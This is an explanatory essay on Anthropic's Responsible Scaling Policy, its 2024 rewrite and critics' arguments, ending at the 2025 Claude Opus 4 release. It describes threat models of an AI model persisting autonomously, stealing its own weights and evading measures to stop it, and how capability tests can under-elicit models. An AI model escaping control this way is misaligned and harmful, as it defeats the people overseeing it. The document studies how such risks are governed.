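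In nuclear power, the first step produces a number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactor designs in which damage to the core would happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and the best existing plants do about a hundred times better. Few such accidents have happened, so engineers calculate the rate by working out which combinations of failures would damage the core and estimating how likely each one is.

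By this standard, a project falls short if nobody understands the system well enough to say how it might fail, because nobody can then show that the risk is tolerable. Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, training continues until a test shows a warning sign.

Campos expected people to answer that nobody had seen a serious danger yet. He pointed out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and that no company could reliably stop people from bypassing its models' safety training. He also quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Feynman thought that unexpected behavior in equipment is a warning, even if nothing terrible has happened so far.

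### The comparison with ISO 31000

Campos compared ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to risk management, with the questions that METR wanted every responsible scaling policy to answer. He took most of his examples of problems from Anthropic's policy.

| METR's question | Nearest step in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe? | Set criteria for how much risk to take and how to measure it | A stated level of acceptable risk, and so a reason to think that a model below the limits is safe |
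| Which protections does a model need, and how will the company catch early warning signs? | Analyse the risks and compare them with the criteria | A systematic search for hazards, including abilities that become dangerous in combination |
| Will the company pause if its protections fall behind? | Choose treatments and plan how to carry them out | A level of risk that the protections have to achieve |
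| How can outsiders check that the company keeps its word? | Monitor, review, record and report | Reports to the people at risk before the company has taken most of the risk |

He thought the last row showed the smallest gap. Anthropic had promised to publish test results where possible, but only after releasing a model.

The comparison is useful, but it makes ISO 31000 look stricter than it is. Campos claimed that the standard ensures that safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level. But the passages he quoted let each organisation set its own criteria, and they allow it to keep a risk or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. A company could follow the guide and still risk other people's lives, but it would have to write down how much risk it was willing to take, which Anthropic had not done. Campos also said that most people working on European standards thought the ISO guidance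 was weak, and that experts in fields such as medical devices thought it was extremely weak.

### Thresholds without numbers

Campos listed three main failures, the most important being that the policies did not put numbers on risk. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" on its own, and unlikely to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand, and he found the other two figures alarming. If a model did one of these things anyway, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the company had misjudged the risk or been unlucky.

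Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, agreed in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. He wanted companies to write down their expected chances of failure in advance. For the steps Anthropic called unlikely, he hoped for at least 99.9% safety and would have accepted 99% as a minimum.

METR's general proposal had a similar problem. One of its example limits was the point at which a model could help most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10% of those people. A company cannot answer that without first deciding how much risk of mass death it will accept.

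Version 1.0 includes some precise numbers for what a model can do. In the tests for autonomy, a model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and it triggers the warning by passing half the tasks. Campos wanted to know how likely a model that passes, say, 40% of the tasks is to cause a disaster, which these numbers don't measure.

He was less fair when he said that Anthropic had labelled the risk from misaligned AI "speculative", because Anthropic used that word for its guesses about ASL-4 and higher. He was right that version 1.0 gave only a few lines of argument for why an ASL-3 model would not escape.

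### What "significant expense" could mean

The security goal for ASL-3 shows why vague terms matter. Anthropic accepted that states might steal a model's weights at "significant expense", but did not say how much expense was significant. It also said that a malicious or careless group that stole and used an ASL-3 model would create a significant risk of catastrophe.

Campos concluded from these statements that Anthropic was accepting a substantial chance that Russia or China would steal a dangerous model, and said he knew of nobody involved with the policies who denied it. The remaining hope was that the thieves would guard the weights well and not do too much damage with them. Mowshowitz called the goal far better than nothing, but he thought a state would probably consider a theft worth the expense. He wanted any company that could not keep out a determined government to say so openly.

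In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, gave his view of what the British government had asked seven companies to disclose. A commenter on the post suggested that Anthropic make a measurable promise that no state could steal the model for less than a stated sum. Anthropic would count the promise as kept if its defences survived a specified test attack by a named independent group.

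The commenter left the details blank, but Anthropic could, for example, set the sum at $100 million and hire an outside team of hackers to spend six months trying to reach the weights. If the team succeeded, Anthropic would have missed its goal and would have to delay training. Publishing these figures would let anyone argue that $100 million was too low or six months too short, while the word "significant" is too vague to argue about usefully.

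Even this version needs some judgement. A six-month test costs far less than $100 million, so somebody has to decide what its failure implies about a much larger attack. Hired hackers also can't threaten an employee's family, as a foreign intelligence service might.

In a later LessWrong thread, a user instead defined strong security by its result, as an 80% to 90% chance that an attempt to steal the weights would fail over two years, even if the theft were one of the Chinese government's top three priorities. Another user objected that nothing is fully secure against states, and that documents defining security levels tend to equate enforcing a policy with being secure. Still, the definition implies a 10% to 20% chance of theft, which a risk manager can use in further calculations.

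### Unforeseen dangers and white knights

The second failure on Campos's list was that companies claimed to scale responsibly without any process for finding all the important dangers. His examples were Fukushima, where everything seemed to go wrong at once, and Chernobyl, where the engineers had not thought such an accident possible. Anthropic had admitted much of this in version 1.0, saying that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive and that it had concentrated on the catastrophes it thought most likely to arise first.

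Mowshowitz worried about the same gap. He expected companies to test for the kinds of escape they had imagined and miss the others, and he did not trust Anthropic's assumption that abilities would grow smoothly between tests. A commenter arguing with Christiano went further and argued that the possibility of a catastrophe from an unknown cause was reason enough to stop scaling, unless a bit more would clearly help with safety.

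Both nuclear accidents Campos cited, however, happened in the industry he held up as a model, so they also show that a formal search for hazards can miss the one that matters. His case would be better if he claimed only that a systematic search finds more than an unsystematic one.

The third failure was what Campos called the white knight clause, METR's suggestion that a company might scale past its own limits if less careful rivals posed a greater danger. He thought this nullified the commitments, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. METR wanted any company that used the clause to justify itself to the government, but Campos doubted this would deter anyone, because a government that had let the situation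 get that bad was probably not paying much attention.

He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version, limited to extreme emergencies. He objected to METR's version partly on principle, because he did not think a company had the right to decide to increase the risk of catastrophe for everyone else.

### Can a 1% risk of extinction be responsible?

Campos had asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. He told them to assume that companies were no better at measuring a model's abilities than in 2023, so a system might be more dangerous than its tests suggested. He reported answers several times higher than 1%, up to 5%. A risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, and 5% a year to about 40%. Even 1% a year is a hundred times the limit on the annual probability of core damage, a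 far smaller disaster, in an American reactor design.

He argued that a company that cannot rule out a 1% chance of extinction should not call its scaling responsible, and suggested "catastrophic scaling" as a more accurate name. The argument applies to any company that cannot show the risk is below 1%, whatever the company believes the risk to be.

The survey is weak evidence about the real level of risk. Campos did not say how many people he had asked, and they came from his own circle. He also switched between a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of catastrophe, although Anthropic's definition of catastrophe starts at thousands of deaths. Other people who took AI risk seriously saw ASL-3 very differently. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Greenblatt wrote that he was not very worried about ASL-3, although he doubted that good policies would bring the overall risk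 from AI down to 1%. But Anthropic had not published its own estimate, which could have shown that Campos was wrong.

Campos proposed the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments" for everyday use. He disliked having "scaling" in the title because it implied the outcome of safety tests that nobody had run yet. He also wanted every such policy to open with a statement that the company was acting alone and in a race, that it could not show that its measures were sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as law. The company would then link to a list of measures that it did consider sufficient. It could promise to follow that list if every other large developer did the same, enforcement was reliable, and governments allowed the companies to cooperate under competition law.

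Mowshowitz didn't like the name either. He thought Anthropic had something close to a responsible policy for deployment, since its firmest promises were about who it would let use a model. But he did not think any company had a responsible policy for deciding which models to train.

### Who would estimate the risk, and how

Campos proposed that a panel, rather than Anthropic alone, supply the missing numbers. A body with no conflict of interest would choose forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a representative range of views. The panel would estimate how likely various governments were to steal an ASL-3 model each year, and how likely a stolen model was to leak or to help someone build a bioweapon. It would also estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests gave any warning. The method would be public, though some of the estimates about theft might have to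 stay private.

Suppose the panel estimates a 20% chance of theft each year, a 10% chance that a stolen model then reaches a group that wants to cause mass death, and a 5% chance that the group succeeds because of it. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.1% a year. These numbers are invented. Risk managers like the exercise because someone who thinks the result is wrong has to say which of the three estimates they would change.

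They also show its main weakness. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from about one in 27,000 to one in 37. A company that reported "0.1%" would seem to know far more than it did, and it might choose the assumptions that gave a comfortable answer. The forums had already produced numbers like this that nobody could check, such as Christiano's tenfold cut in risk and Greenblatt's fivefold cut.

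In 2023 there was no accepted method for estimating these probabilities. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that there was fundamental disagreement about every part of the problem, including "what our current risk is". Campos replied that nuclear engineers had once been in a similar position. He said that before they had good methods, scientists, companies and the public could all believe whatever they liked about the danger, and that the industry became more careful by practising estimation. He also allowed for rough ranges, each covering a factor of ten or more, which would reduce false precision.

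His comparison has limits, because engineers can test a reactor's pumps, valves and other parts separately. Campos himself said that people understand nuclear plants far better than they understand large AI models. A panel's estimate for ASL-3 would therefore have been mostly informed opinion. The public would still have learned more from it than from the word "unlikely", provided the panel published a range and explained its reasons.

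Anthropic also judged its own compliance, a problem that an outside panel would have addressed but better numbers alone could not solve. Mowshowitz said he was reading the policy as if he did not trust the company, because other companies might copy it and their leaders would be under great pressure. He was uneasy that Anthropic could decide a test had been too strict and resume training, though he saw that people would avoid raising an alarm they could never cancel. He thought a company should be free to tighten its policy alone but need outside oversight to loosen it. Another LessWrong user later complained that all the existing policies let a company's leaders decide when the safeguards were good enough, without a promise to explain why.

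### Could a first version grow into a good one?

Dario Amodei told the UK summit that Anthropic's policy was "just a first attempt" and almost certainly imperfect. He expected the company to learn a lot by carrying it out and hoped that companies and governments would improve on one another's versions.

Campos had heard this defence before and asked for an example of an industry that had raised its safety standards substantially within five years. He thought of aviation, but its improvement took decades and many crashes. He thought Anthropic's supporters should say so if they were counting on accidents to improve the policy, or on having decades to improve it.

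The nuclear industry, Campos's favourite, offers a possible counterexample. After the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which introduced intensive inspections and new training. A later EA Forum post praised it as voluntary regulation with real enforcement, and contrasted it with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which people often cite as a failure. But the nuclear companies acted after a meltdown and under government pressure, so the example supports Campos about as much as it supports his opponents. Anthropic's 2024 rewrite did adopt the language of keeping risk "below acceptable levels", but using that phrase does not in itself set a level.

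Hubinger found the essay very frustrating. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient and did not think anyone disputed that. He cared about whether adopting such policies would make stronger laws easier or harder to pass later, and he complained that Campos had given that question one throwaway paragraph. Hubinger thought it would make them easier to pass. He expected repeated opportunities to pass new laws as AI became more important to the economy. He took Campos to be assuming that powerful AI would arrive so soon that governments would never get a chance to revise their first rules.

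Hubinger was right that much of the disagreement came down to this. Campos had said he would welcome an extremely ambitious version of the policies as law, and that he opposed the likely version mainly because governments had little time to correct it. But Hubinger's reply did not address another of Campos's reasons, which did not depend on speed. Campos expected companies to lobby for the weak version, and thought policymakers would struggle to tell it from the strong one because neither quantified the risk.

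Karnofsky had presented the policies in *We're Not Ready* as a good compromise between people with different views of the danger. Campos answered that the strong pushback against them showed the compromise was less robust than Karnofsky claimed.

### A respectable cover for scaling

Some critics thought the policies were misleading as well as inadequate. In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one person wrote that the policies looked like "safety-washing". The term, modeled on "greenwashing", means making a dangerous business look safe without making it much safer.

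The commenter thought the policy in effect allowed Anthropic to continue as long as its own staff and trustees did not consider the risk of a catastrophe too high. They also objected that it covered only disasters that a model causes directly. Anthropic had left out harms to which AI contributes indirectly, which it called important but outside the document's scope. The commenter argued that if governments copied this approach, they would create an impression of safety, neglect the harms AI was already doing and protect companies from accountability. The commenter called this regulatory capture, which means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

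The same person rejected one of Christiano's reasons for doubting a limited pause, which was that unused hardware would pile up and speed up progress afterwards. They argued that scaling itself attracts investment in more and better chips, and that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for such a pile-up.

This position was more radical than Campos's. The commenter accused Anthropic of ignoring established risk management, but also doubted that any kind of risk management could make further scaling safe. Campos thought that better numbers, independent estimates and a name that didn't mislead could make the policies useful.

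A post on the EA Forum made a similar charge against Christiano himself. It said that companies were using his idea to safety-wash scaling, and that his silence was the most conspicuous among people who might have called for a stop. The charge was unfair by the time he published his own post, in which he said that a global pause would be safer and that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

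The charge is easier to support as a prediction about how companies would use the policies than as a claim about why people wrote them. Anthropic had accepted real constraints, such as promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and a company that wanted only to look responsible could have published a policy with much less substance. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for this. But he thought the policy could still do more harm than good if the company used it to argue that it had already done something reasonable and that people who wanted a pause were extremists. He therefore welcomed Amodei's statement at the summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it, and wanted Anthropic to say so in the policy itself.

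## October 2024: the first rewrite and the charge of loosening

Most critics of version 1.0 wanted Anthropic to make the policy more precise. On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with version 2.0, which the company described as more flexible, and people on LessWrong began to argue about how much the policy had loosened.

In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), dated 20 May, Anthropic promised to update the policy soon. It wrote that it had found a clear written policy extremely valuable, and that it mainly wanted to turn high-level safety ideas into practical guidelines for fast-moving organisations and show that these could work as standards. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) posted the piece on LessWrong the same day. One commenter there welcomed a new channel for employees to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Another suggested that if Anthropic didn't want to publish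 the channel's rules, it could show them to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the October rewrite as the result of a year's experience. The company kept its core commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but said it had learned that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its compliance. Zach Stein-Perlman responded on LessWrong with *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), which went through the new text clause by clause, and several Anthropic employees answered him in the comments.

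### What changed in the text

Judged by the wording alone, the changes went in both directions:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold rise or six months of accumulated improvements | Looser |
| Safety margin | Sixfold, as a design target | No fixed size | Looser, though nobody could measure the old margin |
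| Burden of proof | ASL-2 protections are enough until a test triggers | ASL-3 protections apply unless Anthropic can show that the model is far enough from the threshold | Tighter |
| Autonomy | Passing half of a set of tasks brings ASL-3 protections | Similar abilities bring more tests | Looser |
| AI research | Appears only in early guesses about ASL-4 | Has its own threshold, with at least ASL-3 security | New |
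| Weapons of mass destruction | A substantial rise in risk compared with search engines and textbooks | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, compared with what they could find online in 2023 | Clearer |
| Cyberattacks | Can bring ASL-3 protections, like other catastrophic misuse | No threshold, only continuing assessment | Looser |
| Test before an ASL-3 release | World-class experts try for many dozens of hours per topic and fail | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently; no set hours or pass mark | Looser |
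| ASL-4 | Anthropic defines it before training an ASL-3 model | Anthropic defines it before deploying one | Looser |
| Careless rivals | Loosening only in an extreme emergency | Lower safeguards possible if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent protections | Looser |

Version 2.0 loosened many rules but tightened the one on the burden of proof. In 2023, people who wanted a moratorium had complained that Anthropic could keep scaling until a test showed danger. Under the new version, Anthropic must argue in writing that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold, even if no test has shown this. This is a real concession to the critics, although the company's own staff write the case and its own leaders judge it.

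Anthropic also promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and to protect employees who reported breaches. If a model needed ASL-3 protections and no temporary measure was enough, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which kind of protection was missing. In version 1.0 it had promised only that senior staff would meet to decide whether to delete the weights.

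Anthropic dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and the changelog didn't mention the removal. In version 2.0, it promises only to prepare internal procedures for pausing and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that a pause might happen. A company can prepare for a pause without being able to afford one, so the change was a loss for anyone who took the possibility seriously.

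The change to the autonomy rule attracted more attention. Version 1.0 listed five sample tasks, including writing a simple worm that spreads between badly secured computers and adding a hidden flaw to an open-source language model. In version 2.0, Anthropic made abilities of this kind a checkpoint, at which it would test the model further and "aim" to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. It said it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3 protections, but it did not explain what had changed its mind. In a separate LessWrong thread about the announcement, a commenter asked why the company had replaced a worrying ability with a much more dangerous one, the ability to do AI research.

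### How fast is "dramatic acceleration"?

A model would cross the new AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as one year of progress equal to two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024.

The company estimated that each year over that period, developers used 4.2 times more computation, better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, were worth a factor of 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 35 each year. Two years of such growth in one year would multiply it by 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

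Stein-Perlman pointed out that this is a higher bar than "twice as fast" sounds. If AI speeds up research but not the construction of data centres, computation still grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. The other improvements must then contribute a factor of about 290 a year instead of 8.4. That is about 2.7 times the old rate of progress, since 8.4^2.7 is roughly 300.

He also noted that nobody can observe effective compute directly. Researchers infer it from noisy benchmark scores, and by the time they have seen a thousandfold rise over the past year, progress will already be faster than that. Anthropic had partly allowed for this by counting projected rises as well as observed ones, but it would still have to trust a projection enough to act on it, probably when slowing down would be very expensive.

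### One growing model under both rules

Anthropic's growth estimates also allow a comparison of the two testing schedules. By those estimates, a typical developer's effective compute grows about twelvefold a year (4.2 × 2.8), not counting improvements made after the main training run. Suppose a model starts with 100 units, grows steadily at that rate, and becomes dangerous at 600 units. It will reach that point after about eight and a half months. Version 1.0's warning sign is just above 100 units, so the model narrowly passes its first test.

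Under version 1.0, the next test comes after three months, when the model has about 186 units and triggers the warning. If the ASL-3 containment measures are not ready, Anthropic pauses training, with more than five months to spare at the old rate of growth.

Under version 2.0, the model does not need a full assessment at three months, because its effective compute has less than doubled. The six-month rule applies first, when the model has about 346 units. Anthropic wanted to finish such assessments within about a month, and by then the model has about 426 units and is less than two months from the danger level. If the testers are competent, they will say they can't show that the model is far enough from the threshold, and Anthropic will have to apply ASL-3 protections. If its security is not ready, Anthropic is not allowed to train an equally or more capable model until it is.

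Both rules can therefore lead to a pause, but the second leaves less time to correct mistakes. The difference also depends on the level at which the warning sign appears. If the tests are less sensitive than Anthropic hoped and nothing triggers below 300 units, both rules catch the model after six months. Anthropic said it dropped the sixfold margin because of this sort of uncertainty, writing that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. It dropped the three-month interval because the schedule had forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them.

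These arguments are reasonable. A precise margin that nobody can measure gives false comfort, and two good assessments a year may catch more than four hurried ones. But Anthropic could have kept a minimum margin as a rough precaution, just as engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load even when they don't know the steel's exact strength.

Version 1.0 also required Anthropic's leaders to amend the policy before resuming training if they thought a warning was a false alarm, and outsiders would have seen the amendment. Under version 2.0, no fixed test result triggers the process, so leaders make the same judgement as part of an ordinary assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about the decision before the model's release, but the policy does not change.

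### What "routinely" commits Anthropic to

Stein-Perlman saw a further gap in the testing schedule. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment of whether effective compute had risen fourfold or six months had passed, and would do a full assessment only if one of these had happened. He thought six months was fine for the time being, but he objected to "routinely" and wanted Anthropic to promise plainly to do a full assessment at least every six months.

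An Anthropic employee replied that this made no sense, because Stein-Perlman had just described the policy as requiring a full assessment at least every six months and was now asking for the same thing. Stein-Perlman answered that if "routinely" meant every two months, Anthropic could make a preliminary check at five and a half months, find that no full assessment was due, and not check again until seven and a half months. The growing model above would have about 473 units by then.

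He was right about the text. Anthropic did write that a full assessment should "ideally" finish within about a month of the model's becoming notably more capable, which would rule out so long a gap. But this was only an ideal, so missing it would not break a commitment. Another commenter thought "at least every six months" was also inaccurate because the new rule seemed to set when an assessment starts, not when it ends. The commenter found this change very reasonable, since nobody knows in advance how long a thorough assessment will take.

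Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended to test at least every six months. He invited the employee to say directly that the company would do so until it next changed the policy, but the thread contains no such statement. He cared because he compared AI companies' safety commitments, and wording like this made it harder for him to write that Anthropic "has clearly committed to X". An employee who knows the company's intentions can fill a gap in the wording without noticing it. But if Anthropic ran its next full assessment after eight months, an outsider, who has only the wording to go on, could not show that it had broken its commitment.

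His other reason was what people on the forum called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks fears of catastrophic AI are exaggerated. A policy passes if it would still be adequate when adopted by a company whose leaders did not believe in the danger. Such a company would probably read "routinely" in whatever way suited it. The test was fair because Anthropic had said it wanted its policy to be "exportable".

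### The lapses of the first year

Along with the rewrite, Anthropic published the results of its first review of its own compliance. It had found a small number of cases in which it had not met the full letter of version 1.0, and gave these examples:

- It finished one set of tests three days late.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others, and had not been clear about how and where it should record such changes.
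- It ran some tests without standard techniques that might have brought out slightly better performance. One is to have the model reason step by step before it answers, and another is to let it try several times and keep the best answer.

Anthropic judged that none of this made its models meaningfully less safe, because it used the three extra days to improve the tests, the replacement tasks measured autonomy more accurately, and the models were still well short of the thresholds.

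None of the commenters in Stein-Perlman's thread treated the three-day delay as important. One presumed it came from the awkward old rule, which seemed to require each round of tests to finish within three months of the last. The commenters were more interested in whether Anthropic had described the other two lapses accurately.

Stein-Perlman did not believe the company's statement that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". In its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had written that it expected it had substantially under-elicited the model, meaning that its tests had probably missed much of what the model could do. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team who had worked on the rewrite then put it more precisely, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have taken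 it across them. Stein-Perlman had already said he agreed with this.

The two sides agreed about the danger, and Stein-Perlman was right about the wording. Version 1.0 had also called for testing with close to the best elicitation techniques Anthropic had, and asking a model to reason step by step was already common practice. This lapse was the most serious of the three because every other safeguard in the policy depended on the tests. It did little harm in 2024 only because the models were not close to dangerous.

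### A mistaken accusation about the "yellow line"

Stein-Perlman's harshest criticism was about the autonomy tasks, and he later withdrew it. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had called a 50% success rate on five such tasks a "yellow line". He took this to mean that the company had turned version 1.0's threshold for ASL-3 into a mere warning. Anthropic now said that the old policy had been ambiguous about whether changing the tasks required an amendment. He thought this was false and wrote that he would call it a lie, except that the Anthropic staff he had spoken to genuinely seemed not to understand the problem.

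An Anthropic employee, presumably Evan Hubinger (another commenter called him Evan), replied that only the terminology differed. Anthropic staff used "yellow line" for the test score beyond which they could no longer rule out that a model had reached the real threshold, or "red line". Stein-Perlman was not persuaded, because he saw nothing in version 1.0 that let Anthropic judge whether a model with a passing score was really at ASL-3.

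Another commenter then reread the text and decided that Evan was basically right. The appendix described a type of task that would take a human expert two to eight hours and was a simpler step towards full self-replication. It gave the five tasks as examples and placeholders, and Anthropic had written that they would almost certainly change. On this reading, the threshold was half of all tasks of that type, of which the five were just a sample.

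This commenter still found fault with the test. A yellow line ought to trigger before the red line, but a sample of five tasks is too small to guarantee that. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has already reached the red line, yet it has an even chance of passing no more than two of the five and so missing the yellow line. Even a model that can do 60% of them would miss it about a third of the time. The generous pass mark of one success in ten tries may have made up for this. If it did not, the commenter concluded, the company had either chosen a poor test or thought the five tasks unusually easy without saying so.

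Stein-Perlman apologised, marked the criticism in his post as wrong, and said he believed he had corrected it everywhere he had made it in public. He did not withdraw his complaint about "routinely". Anthropic was fair to call the original language ambiguous, because the commenter who corrected Stein-Perlman had also called it confusing, and it had misled Stein-Perlman, who read these policies far more closely than most people do. But Anthropic had written that language, and without the review it might never have told anyone outside the company that it had changed the tasks.

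### Vaguer safeguards and the missing auditor

The ASL-3 safeguards also became less specific. Version 1.0 listed particular measures, such as keeping users' inputs and a model's outputs for at least 30 days, and limiting access to training techniques to people who needed it. Version 2.0 mostly described the result the safeguards had to achieve, so that Anthropic could change the methods as it learned more.

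SaferAI, Campos's organisation, lowered Anthropic's score after the rewrite and said that the new policy was weaker and vaguer. Stein-Perlman went through the claim item by item and agreed that the bar for dangerous autonomy had become much higher and that the rules for releasing an ASL-3 model were somewhat weaker. He did not think the threshold for weapons or the security standard was clearly weaker. He thought the policy as a whole was vaguer, but that SaferAI was wrong to suggest that version 1.0 had contained precisely defined thresholds and protections.

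He changed his mind about security during the discussion. At first he complained that Anthropic had dropped many specific measures. Anthropic had also promised in version 1.0 to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once the research organisation RAND had released a report on protecting model weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list and did not mention this among the lapses in its announcement.

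Another commenter, whom Stein-Perlman called Ryan, answered that the new standard was more specific where it mattered most. Anthropic now named the attackers it had to keep out, among them criminal groups, corporate spies and most of its own employees, and those it did not, chiefly state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Stein-Perlman accepted this. He wrote that he wished companies could commit firmly to particular measures, but nobody yet knew which would be best, and a company that committed too early would waste resources. He now preferred promises about results, if someone outside the company checked them.

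Hatfield-Dodds replied that he knew of no third party able to carry out such an audit, and called it "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". He cited a post in which METR said it had no formal oversight of AI companies. Anthropic had committed to asking outside experts for comments and was funding new testing organisations.

Another reply disputed his reading of that post. METR had said that it was excited to try auditing, but that its earlier work had been confidential and it had not had enough access for a proper evaluation. The reply argued that Anthropic could give METR better access before a release and let it publish its findings. Someone from METR then confirmed part of what each side had said. METR did not have enough staff to promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading company, they wrote, but companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger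 constraint than METR's capacity. They added that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that nobody could do anything useful.

The METR commenter suggested less demanding kinds of oversight, such as reviewing a company's test plans or placing a METR employee inside the company to observe. The commenter added that if METR missed a test because it was too busy, it would probably want to say publicly that the company was not to blame. This was a strong answer to Hatfield-Dodds because it came from the organisation he had cited. The yearly outside review in version 2.0 is not a substitute, because Anthropic limited it to whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's capabilities without checking whether the report was right.

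### Who decides

Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic has shown that a model is far enough from a threshold, and whether its safeguards are good enough. In October 2024 the chief executive was Dario Amodei and the officer was Jared Kaplan, who had just replaced Sam McCandlish. All three were co-founders. One commenter in Stein-Perlman's thread asked why the board or the Trust did not decide, and guessed that Anthropic had thought the Trust too slow or not well enough informed. The commenter also suggested giving the officer a three-year contract that nobody could end early.

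In the separate LessWrong thread about the announcement, one critic wrote that Anthropic's commitments now depended on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan rather than on tests chosen in advance. Another user thought this was exaggerated, because version 1.0 had not fully specified its tests either, and under version 2.0 the two men decide only after staff have written a report arguing that the model is below the threshold. The user argued that this gives them an extra chance to say no, rather than the power to simply declare a model safe.

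The critic withdrew both points but kept the conclusion. Version 1.0 had at least aimed for objective conditions, such as passing half the tasks, whereas the new conditions depended on an internal process that outsiders could not see. The critic suspected that Anthropic had always relied on rough judgment to estimate the risk, and was disappointed to see it write this into the policy. The defender describes the procedure more accurately. But staff who write such a report know that their chief executive wants to release the model, and the chief executive's right to block the release is a weak safeguard because no one has more to gain from approving it.

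The defender did worry that Anthropic could, in principle, rely on temporary measures indefinitely. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't ready, the two leaders can approve quicker substitutes that give the same level of assurance, and Anthropic set no time limit on them.

A footnote to the rules on changing the policy may have been the largest loosening. In it, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote was much closer to METR's escape clause, which Campos had said would nullify the commitments, than to version 1.0's exception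 for extreme emergencies.

Stein-Perlman did not object to the idea. He thought Anthropic should distinguish between a company that stays behind the leaders, and so adds little risk, and one that is trying to win the race. A company trying to win might add a lot of risk and still be right to go ahead if its rivals would do worse. But he wanted such a company to warn of the danger in terms nobody could mistake for reassurance, for example by publishing how many people it expected its models to kill each year.

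## May 2025: the first ASL-3 model and two disputed commitments

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was the first time that the burden of proof it had taken on in October 2024 made a difference. All its earlier models had been at ASL-2. By the next day, critics were saying that Anthropic had quietly dropped one promise and weakened another before the release.

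### Why Opus 4 got stronger protections

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained its decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

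Anthropic had expected this. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 protections, whether or not it had shown they were necessary, so it could find their faults early. It reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model didn't need them.

Further testing did not settle the question. Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that more than nine months after the release, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial whose results it had yet to publish. A rule that applies whenever the risk is in doubt can therefore keep a company under strict protections for a long time without proof that it needs them.

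The same rule may also have required ASL-3 for other Anthropic models. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 because its improvement over 3.7 Sonnet was more modest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that anyone could rule out the danger from Sonnet 4 either, since models already beat expert virologists on some of the best available tests. He had the same doubt about other companies' models.

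### What the company put in place

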